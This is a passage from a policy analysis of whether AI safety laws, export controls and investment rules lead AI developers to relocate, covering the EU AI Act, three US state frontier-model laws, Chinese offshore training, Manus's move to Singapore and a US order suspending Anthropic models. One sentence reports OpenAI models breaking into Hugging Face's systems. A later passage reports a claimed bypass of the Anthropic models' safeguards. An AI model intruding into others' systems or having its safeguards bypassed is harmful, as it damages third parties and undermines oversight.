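The cost of compliance gives companies a reason to avoid the Act. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that it can reach €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17 per cent to development costs. That would burden a start-up far more than a frontier developer, which can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single training run. They also acknowledge that little avoidance of the Act had been documented when they wrote, so their examples come from other fields and show what companies might do. The EU can also respond to avoidance. In 2018 its Court of Justice ruled that crops made with newer mutation techniques fall under the rules on genetic modification, which closed part of the gap that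 seed producers had used.

The most important open question for frontier developers is whether the Act covers models they use only internally. According to Weil, it generally does not, provided the model is not essential to a product or service and does not affect individuals' rights. It is debatable whether a model that only writes a product's code is essential to that product.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out four readings of Article 2 under which the Act would cover internal use, then tests them against objections such as the research exemption. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, shows why it matters whether the Act covers internal use. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI's report attributed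 the broadest confirmed role to a research model it had never released.

Where a developer's staff work may affect whether the law applies, even though it is irrelevant to sales. Article 2 also covers "deployers", the organisations that use AI systems, if they are established or located in the EU. A developer with engineers in Dublin or Paris using an unreleased system could fall under that clause, while one whose engineers all work in San Francisco would not. The duties on deployers are light for most systems, so this is a weak reason to move a laboratory, and blocking the European offices' access to the system would be far cheaper.

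## California, New York and Illinois: threats to leave and changes of incorporation

Moving a laboratory between American states is much easier than moving it between countries. Staff don't need visas, federal law stays the same, and a company can change its state of registration with a shareholder vote and some paperwork. If strict AI rules drive developers away, the effect should show up early in California, New York and Illinois, the three states that have passed laws on frontier models.

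### SB 1047 and the warnings of departures

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire independent auditors every year. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, the bill also placed duties on companies that supply computing power, and the shutdown clause was one of its most controversial parts.

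OpenAI wrote to Wiener that August that the bill would slow innovation and could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Investors and start-up founders gave similar warnings. Wiener replied that the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, so moving the headquarters would achieve nothing. (Anthropic, which had asked for changes, decided after the amendments that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.)

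Wiener had the stronger legal argument, because his bill defined a developer by what it trained, not where it was based. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He noted in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, but his main objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were. He had also worried publicly about a chilling effect on the industry. Members of Congress, academics and open-source developers opposed the bill too, so it is hard to say how much talk of companies leaving contributed to the veto.

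### Whom the three laws bind

A year later Newsom signed a milder bill by the same senator, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois delays its main duties until 2028. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as one template with local additions.

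All three laws cover a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Developers have heavier duties if their combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model before releasing it, tell the state about serious safety incidents, and regularly send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit.

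The definitions in California's SB 53 don't depend on where a company is headquartered or incorporated, or on where it trains its models (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company that is based in Texas and trains its models there meets the definition as easily as one in San Francisco. A company also can't avoid the law by keeping a model off the market, because its risk plan has to cover internal use.

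The limits on California's reach come from outside the statute. California's courts presume that state laws don't govern conduct wholly outside the state. Under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause, federal courts can also strike down state laws that discriminate against trade between states or burden it too heavily. A developer with no customers, staff or computers in California could probably rely on those limits, but one that sells there would struggle to do so. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from the offspring of closely confined sows, even though nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states.

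The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers a frontier model only if someone builds, releases or runs it at least partly in New York. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this clause could help the law survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause. The law still has a broad reach, because one team working on a model in Manhattan or one business customer in Buffalo would probably be enough to bring the model under it.

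New York also prohibits large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state until they have filed a statement of who owns them and paid a share of the regulator's costs. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains a similar prohibition, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day without a filing. The rest of the Illinois law does not specify a location, and neither does California's law.

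| Law | Status | Connecting factor | Does a new headquarters or state of incorporation escape it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in September 2024 | Training a covered model | No |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Training a frontier model | No, except perhaps for some staff protections |
| RAISE Act (New York) | In force from January 2027 | Developing, deploying or operating a model at least partly in New York | No |
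| SB 315 (Illinois) | In force from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Training a frontier model; for the filing duty, the same test as New York's | No |

The exception in California is whistleblower protection. SB 53 puts its protections for employees who report dangers in the state's Labor Code, and employment law usually applies where the employee works. If a developer moved its safety team to Texas, those employees might therefore lose the protections. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

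Reorganizing a corporate group on paper is also a poor way to avoid these laws, because all three count affiliates' revenue. New York also requires a new filing whenever a model changes owner. An earlier version of the RAISE Act went further by letting regulators look behind corporate structures set up in bad faith, according to Best Law Firms' *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies*, but the legislature replaced that version in March 2026.

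A developer has more to gain from changing its training method than from moving, much as Genentech changed its method by using synthetic DNA. The final RAISE Act leaves out "distilled" models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. A company that distilled someone else's model and stayed below 10^26 operations would fall outside all three states' laws.

### The price of leaving three states

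To escape these laws, a developer would have to stop serving customers in all three states, which together produce about a quarter of American economic output. Suppose it sells $10 billion a year in the United States, keeps 30 per cent of each extra sale as profit, and earns a quarter of its sales in these states. Leaving would cost it $750 million a year in profit ($10 billion × 0.25 × 0.3), compared with the $20 million the first section assumed for compliance.

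Even breaking the laws would cost a developer less than leaving these states. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois can fine it up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that committed ten violations in each state in the first year would owe at most $66 million ($10 million in California and $28 million in each of the other two). Davis Wright Tremaine assumes that developers will keep operating in these states and concludes that the three laws have in effect become a national standard.

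The best-known departures from California have explanations other than AI regulation. In July 2024 Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, said he would move the headquarters of X and SpaceX from California to Texas, citing a new state law about schools and children's gender identity. A month later he publicly supported SB 1047. xAI trains in Memphis and OpenAI has a very large data centre in Abilene, Texas, because both needed land and a great deal of electricity quickly. SB 53 covers their models regardless of where the computers are.

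These cases do not support the idea that AI safety laws push developers out of a state. But they are only a few prominent ones, and a systematic count like GovAI's survey of 375 releases would be much stronger evidence. It is also early, because two of the three laws have not yet taken effect.

### OpenAI and the attorneys general

The most serious report of a possible departure concerned a dispute over charity law. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit business under its control. When it tried to restructure that business, the attorneys general of California and Delaware examined whether the charity was getting a fair deal. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the plan. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street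 Journal*, $19 billion of funding was at risk. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had no concrete plans to move.

That sum would have paid for almost any move, but it is doubtful that moving would have removed the obstacle. California's attorney general supervises charities from other states if they do business or hold assets in California, so a new headquarters in Texas would not have ended the review while OpenAI kept assets and offices in California. Delaware's power came from the nonprofit's incorporation there, so moving the head office would not have affected it.

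OpenAI settled with California and Delaware in October 2025. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company agreed to keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the new for-profit company in California. This promise is limited by the directors' duties under Delaware law. The nonprofit must also give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it agrees to move either headquarters out of the state. That would give California time to go to court, but the agreement doesn't set a penalty for leaving. Critics thought the wider deal was "full of holes", according to the headline of Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

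Delaware obtained undertakings from OpenAI on AI safety. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the for-profit company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. A committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI's state of incorporation affects its safety duties only because a charity controls the company, and Delaware's attorney general would not have the same basis for seeking such undertakings from an ordinary company.

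OpenAI signed the California agreement four weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. If the company had regarded the new law as a good reason to leave, that would have been an odd moment to promise to stay. (It also badly needed the attorney general's approval, so the promise doesn't prove that the law was painless.)

### Delaware, Nevada and Texas

About two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware, wherever they operate. Delaware has a specialised court that decides company disputes without a jury, and its many past rulings help lawyers predict how it will decide new cases. Investors know the system and often expect companies to use it. Anthropic, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and OpenAI's for-profit company are incorporated in Delaware and have their headquarters in California.

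Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs relations among its shareholders, directors and officers. That law determines, for example, when shareholders can sue directors over a bad decision. The state of incorporation does not determine which safety, privacy or employment laws the company must obey.

Some companies have left Delaware because of shareholder suits. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's pay package at the carmaker Tesla, worth about $56 billion, after a suit by a shareholder who had owned nine shares. Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas that June, and Delaware's supreme court restored the package in December 2025. Since 2025 Texas has let listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3 per cent, for shareholders who sue on the company's behalf, and Tesla adopted the maximum. At a company worth $1 trillion,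 that is $30 billion of stock. In Nevada, directors are generally liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, a large backer of AI start-ups, moved its main company from Delaware to Nevada in 2025.

Musk founded xAI as a Nevada company in 2023. SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026, had moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas two years earlier. Incorporation in Nevada or Texas does not change xAI's obligations under SB 53. The takeover makes the law's heavier duties harder to avoid, because SpaceX's revenue now counts towards the $500 million threshold.

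xAI's own conduct confirms that a Nevada registration is no shield. In December 2025 it sued to block a separate California law, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. A company that could avoid California's rules through its place of incorporation would have had no reason to sue.

Incorporation can still affect safety indirectly. Shareholders may sue the directors of a Delaware company if they make no real effort to oversee a risk that is critical to the business. After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, Boeing's directors settled such a case in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Shareholders of a frontier developer could bring a similar suit after a disaster. This would be harder in Nevada, and in Texas many shareholders would own too little stock to sue.

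In March 2025, weeks after reports that Meta was considering leaving, Delaware responded to the departures with a law that made it harder to challenge deals with controlling shareholders and narrowed shareholders' access to company records. Companies could credibly threaten to leave Delaware because re-registering elsewhere is cheap and changes the law that applies to their directors. Delaware also gets more than a quarter of its revenue from company registrations, so it had a lot to lose. A threat to leave California over SB 53 is less credible because moving is expensive and the law still applies afterwards.

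### Does regulation drive AI away?

OpenAI has argued to national governments that regulation affects where companies develop AI. In March 2025 it asked the US federal government to shield developers from state AI bills in exchange for voluntary cooperation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), which argues against loosening AI rules in the name of national security, quotes OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" would send AI development to places with minimal oversight. In an April 2025 submission to the British government, OpenAI wrote that companies choose where to train according to "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance".

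Abiri separates the argument into three claims: compliance diverts money from research, reviews delay products while rivals go ahead, and talent and capital leave for friendlier places. He answers the claim about delay by citing China, which has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. The Chinese company Baidu waited about six months for its chatbot's security assessment. On talent and capital, he relies on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's weaker technology industry mostly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, immigration policy and rigid labour markets.

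Abiri also argues that good rules can speed companies up. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which firms test new products under supervision. It cut the average time to authorisation by 40 per cent, and firms that completed their tests later attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. IBM reported that common standards for recording where data comes from reduced clearance time for outside data by 58 per cent.

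That evidence is weaker than Abiri suggests. The regulator chose which firms entered the sandbox, and promising firms attract investment anyway. IBM adopted its data standards voluntarily, so we can infer little from its experience about a legal duty. Neither example concerns where companies locate, and neither justifies his broad claim that investment flows towards regulated markets. The reply based on China is better, though it mainly shows that developers put up with rules in a market they want.

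OpenAI's argument treats very different laws alike. Its British submission concerned copyright, and there the place of training can decide which law applies, as Getty's case against Stability AI showed. A developer that dislikes British copyright law therefore has a good reason to train in Texas. But leaving California would not free it from SB 53, which covers its models wherever it trains them. In a survey that Abiri cites, 43 per cent of British founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad, but they also complained of a shortage of capital and skilled staff, and founders who consider moving may not do so.

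The record so far therefore supports Abiri on whether developers leave, but a threat to leave can influence legislation even if no one does. After SB 1047 was vetoed, its successor, SB 53, left out the shutdown clause, the duty of reasonable care and compulsory audits. New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $30 million and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that cut the maximum fine to $3 million, removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. CSIS finds that, in general, the strictest state bills fail and those that resemble what companies already do become law.

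Audits are the most telling example. California's legislature added them to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed them before the final vote, and New York dropped them too. Illinois, where none of the leading developers is based, kept them. This pattern is consistent with states giving way where they had AI jobs to lose. But Illinois acted last, when companies had already accepted most of the template, and lobbyists had many arguments besides departure, so this contrast alone can't settle whether threats to leave swayed the states.

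Companies also have easier ways to oppose state AI laws than moving. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a political fund with more than $100 million. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly. Congress dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, but that December President Trump ordered a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws. If Congress agreed, developers would be free of the overridden laws in California, New York and Illinois without moving.

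## Chinese developers: training and headquarters moved to Southeast Asia

American developers have mostly stayed where they were when the EU and US states regulated them. Since 2025, however, several Chinese developers have trained models in Southeast Asia, and one well-known start-up has moved its headquarters to Singapore. The companies wanted American chips and investment, which US export controls and investment rules restricted. AI safety law had little to do with either move.

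### Buying a chip and renting one

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on how powerful the chip is, which country it is going to and who will receive it. Since November 2023 the rules have treated companies headquartered in China and their foreign subsidiaries as Chinese, wherever they take delivery. Doubts later arose about subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, but BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the licence requirement still applied to them, according to Quartz (2026). A Chinese company therefore could not avoid the requirement by buying chips through a Malaysian subsidiary.

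Chinese developers needed no export licence to rent chips that stayed outside China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a BIS opinion of January 2009, which held that selling computing power over a network is not an export. BIS repeated the opinion in 2014. A Malaysian company could therefore buy the chips, install them in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese developer whose engineers logged in from Beijing. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, notes that such rentals were lawful even when the data centre was in the United States.

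In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chips worldwide and put some limits on renting them. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

### Who trained abroad

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a reprint of the report, cites two people with direct knowledge. The companies typically leased data centres owned and run by non-Chinese firms. Offshore training had risen steadily since April 2025, when Washington restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

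Tan cites a report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia to train AI for finance and science, and another that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips. ByteDance was planning a larger cluster in Malaysia with Aolani Cloud, according to Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. The cluster would have about 36,000 chips and could cost more than $2.5 billion.

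The table shows roughly how long each cluster would need to perform 10^26 operations, the amount of training that brings a developer under the California, New York and Illinois laws. The estimates are based on each chip performing 10^15 useful operations a second, a little under half its rated speed.

| Company | Location | Chips | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indonesia | 2,300 | About 17 months |
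| Tencent | Japan | 15,000 | About 11 weeks |
| ByteDance (planned) | Malaysia | 36,000 | About a month |

INF Tech's cluster was too small to build a leading model from scratch, as Tan acknowledges. The other two clusters were big enough to train a model that would count as frontier under American state laws.

These reports rest mostly on anonymous sources, and nobody has published a count of which models the companies trained where. The case that export controls caused the move is still fairly strong. Offshore training grew after the H20 restriction, and the main exception was DeepSeek, which had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans and trained at home. A company that the controls hurt less had less reason to leave. (DeepSeek was also working closely with the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, so the comparison isn't perfect.)

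Some of the growth comes from the region's supply of land and electricity, and from Alibaba and ByteDance also using its data centres to serve customers outside China. Estimates of the Chinese share of demand vary. McKinsey's *Beyond the spillover* puts Chinese platforms at 30 per cent of the demand from the largest cloud companies in East and Southeast Asia outside mainland China, with Western providers making up the rest. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, writes that Chinese firms dominate the region's rental market. Both can be right, because big American companies often build their own data centres rather than rent.

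Chinese companies may not send private data out of the country, so they still had to customise models for Chinese clients at home. They were also increasingly using Chinese chips for inference, the work of answering users' requests. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* reports that ByteDance also planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Washington let Nvidia sell them in China. The Malaysian hardware would have cost about 18 per cent of that.

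The training was a real move, but an unusually light one. The engineers could stay where they were and the landlord owned the machines.

### Washington changes the connecting factor

For most of this period the US government could have restricted rentals by attaching conditions to chip exports, but it chose not to. Tan suggests this was because rentals kept Chinese companies dependent on American technology and may have let American intelligence agencies see what they were doing. Tan adds that Washington could carry out the threat of a ban only once, and that a ban might push data centres in the region towards Chinese chips. However, it made little sense to forbid the sale of a chip to a rival while letting the rival use the same chip over the internet.

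In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against exporting certain chips to China with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States, and require the recipient to screen out unauthorised remote users. The revision reopened a path for sales of Nvidia's H200, as described in IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. But the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act the same month, which would let BIS regulate remote access directly, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

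ByteDance was still planning its Malaysian cluster in March, after the January change. This is weak evidence that Chinese companies had reasons to go abroad besides being unable to buy chips at home. The H200 is older and slower than the Blackwell chips on offer in Malaysia, and Beijing was unenthusiastic about importing it.

By November Chinese companies expected a crackdown. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported on the 12th that they were trying to rent more capacity abroad, for fear that a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive would lead Washington to act. Four days later it did. The rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and has two main parts:

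- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if they know that it will provide significant computing power to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The licence requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later.
- Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The exporter must report such exempt sales.

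"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. A Blackwell B200 scores about 36,000, so the threshold is roughly 330 chips. INF Tech's cluster is about seven times the threshold and ByteDance's planned cluster more than a hundred times. Garcia Herrero says the threshold covers almost any AI data centre.

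The rule doesn't ban rentals outright, because BIS will review applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommendation systems, so ByteDance could keep using rented chips to recommend videos but would need a licence to train a large language model on them. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. As the rule is only weeks old, there is no good evidence yet on where the displaced training will go.

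Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says BIS's assertions in the rule about the legal status of earlier rentals are contestable. Companies that relied on the 2009 opinion may therefore have to defend past contracts as well as renegotiate current ones. This adds to R, the legal risk of a move in the first section's test.

Washington had effectively tied its controls to the nationality of the company using the chips instead of the chips' location. A Chinese developer can't escape the new rule by moving its training from Malaysia to Japan or Brazil. It might still rent computers inside the United States, since a sale there isn't an export. Tan had warned that a rule covering only foreign data centres would encourage this, and the House bill would cover both foreign and American ones.

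In terms of Lancieri and colleagues' game, Washington tolerated the evasion for about 22 months, from April 2025 to the February deadline, before escalating. Tan reports that Chinese customers had signed five- to seven-year contracts for much of the region's capacity, so some may be paying for computers they can no longer lawfully use for training.

Host countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and new licence rules, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. These penalties resemble the trade sanctions that Trager and co-authors proposed for countries without certified AI regulators, except that one government sets the terms. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, reports that members of Congress want to add more export controls to the annual defence bill.

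### Manus goes to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent that browses the internet, writes reports and does similar jobs for its user. Butterfly Effect, a start-up founded in 2022 that had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched it in March 2025. Within weeks, the company raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm.

American law complicated that investment. Since January 2025, Treasury rules have required American investors to report some investments in Chinese AI companies and have prohibited others. The rules treat a company as Chinese if it is incorporated in China, has its headquarters there, does most of its business there, or is at least half owned by Chinese citizens or companies. A company that only re-registered abroad could still count as Chinese under the other tests.

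Manus did more than re-register. In the summer of 2025 it became a Singapore company, closed its Chinese offices and laid off staff there. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) says that the new incorporation let the parent company get past the US investment restrictions. That is the press's account of the motive, and the order of events supports it only partly, because Benchmark had invested before the move. A Singapore company could also raise more American money later, and it could buy American AI models that their developers don't offer in China. (The next section takes up US controls on those models.)

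The move worked well for a few months. Meta bought Manus at the end of December 2025 for more than $2 billion, about four times its valuation earlier that year.

### China unwinds the sale

Chinese authorities opened an investigation soon after Meta announced the purchase. Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). In spring 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered the companies to undo the deal on national security grounds.

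By June, Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). On 11 August, Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of the data they had created since 29 December, the day of the purchase. It gave affected users until 23 August to make copies. ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) notes that the company attributed this to regulatory requirements "in specific parts of the world" without naming them. The state newspaper China Daily called the separation a rare reversal of a prominent cross-border technology deal (*Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*, 2026).

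A Chinese agency cancelled an American company's purchase of Manus, a Singapore company. China had several ways to do this that didn't depend on where Manus was registered.

The founders are the most obvious remaining tie between China and a developer that has moved abroad. China can regulate its citizens abroad, and Chinese law allows the authorities to stop citizens from leaving the country on national security grounds. Few founders would want to spend the rest of their careers avoiding China, where they have family and colleagues.

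Butterfly Effect built Manus in China, and Chinese law restricts the export of certain technologies regardless of who owns them afterwards. In 2020 Beijing added recommendation algorithms to its export control list, which let it approve or block any sale of TikTok's American business that included them. Moving code and know-how to Singapore could also count as an export from China. China's planning agency also reviews foreign purchases of Chinese businesses for security risks, and it evidently regarded Manus as a Chinese business.

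China could also put pressure on the buyer. Meta's services are blocked there, but Chinese companies spent about $18 billion on advertising with Meta in 2024, roughly a tenth of Meta's revenue. Judging from these figures, Meta probably didn't want to risk that income for a $2 billion start-up, but it hasn't explained why it complied.

The Chinese government reversed the sale but not the relocation. Manus was still based in Singapore in September 2026, with its founders back in charge, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026). Its ownership was unresolved, and there was talk of Tencent becoming its largest shareholder. If Tencent went further and became its parent company, Manus would again count as Chinese under the American rules it had relocated to satisfy.

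### China's list of 23 technologies

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. Under the draft, as described in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

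ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The proposal therefore already has some force.

A Chinese developer whose chatbot is on the restricted list could serve customers in Thailand from computers in China without a licence. If it copied the model to a data centre in Malaysia, perhaps to give faster answers, it would need one. A model trained in Malaysia is harder to classify. Its weights would never have been in China, but the engineers would probably have used methods developed there, and those methods might be on the list.

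If the list had been in force in 2025, Manus might also have needed a licence to move its agent technology to Singapore, months before any sale to Meta.

BIS now looks at where a company and its parent have their headquarters, while the Chinese draft rules depend on where the technology originated. A founder who moves to Singapore can satisfy the BIS test, although since November the chips have needed a licence to get there. The Chinese draft would still cover code that the founder's engineers first wrote in China.

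### Would a safety law have the same effect?

These cases are good evidence that developers can move training quickly when they have to. The example in the first section used an assumed cost of $400 million for relocating a laboratory and its computers. That figure is far too high for a developer willing to rent, since ByteDance and Tencent needed only a provider with the right chips.

These moves are poor predictors of how developers will respond to safety duties because the incentive to move was much larger. Suppose that renting abroad costs a developer $50 million a year more than training at home. A company that would lose $1 billion a year without enough chips should pay the extra, even if the arrangement lasts less than two years. A company facing the $20 million transparency duty from the earlier example should not, however long the duty lasts. A developer can also meet a transparency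 duty by hiring some staff and writing the reports, but it can't end a chip shortage by spending more on compliance.

A strict enough safety law would affect developers more like a chip shortage does. If a country prohibited training runs above a certain size, or made developers wait a year for a permit, the cost could easily exceed $50 million, and foreign data centres would be attractive. The AI convention is much less strict. It requires states to consider whether to ban certain uses of AI but sets no limit on training.

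A government that did limit training would also need a way to regulate developers who rented chips abroad. The United States could do this in Malaysia because the chips contain American technology, so its export law still applies to them there. Norway has no such power over a data centre in India. Its law would have to cover Norwegian companies wherever they train, and a company could respond by moving its headquarters out of Norway.

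## The United States: whether a developer could leave

A Norwegian developer might escape a strict law on training by moving its headquarters, because Norway controls neither the chips nor the money the developer would need abroad. American developers are in a different position. No leading one has tried to leave the United States, so there is no direct evidence of whether it could. But in June 2026 the US government cut off foreigners' access to an American developer's best models within hours.

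### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, only to selected organisations. On the evening of Friday 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to the company that it now needed an export licence to supply either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the requirement covered its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

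An administration official said in Axios' *Scoop* that the government acted because another company had claimed it could bypass the models' safeguards, Anthropic had refused to pause the release, and the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Press reports identified the other company as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, as saying that the bypass technique made a cyber weapon operable.

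Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

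Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right, because the government did not publish its evidence at the time. Some observers suspected a grudge. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the export control bureau, BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

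Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models. Access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 went first to American organisations, and Anthropic had to coordinate with the government before extending it to foreign partners (MLex, 2026).

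BIS used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that such letters usually concern sales to specific foreign customers, so one covering every foreigner was unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Kessler said that no other department had to sign off. He added that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models, according to S&P Global (2026).

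### Austria's invitation

Within two days of the order, a European Commission spokesperson said that the Commission was assessing the practical consequences and that measures should not discriminate against partners (Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says* (2026)). The next day Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, called on Washington to cooperate and wrote that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026).

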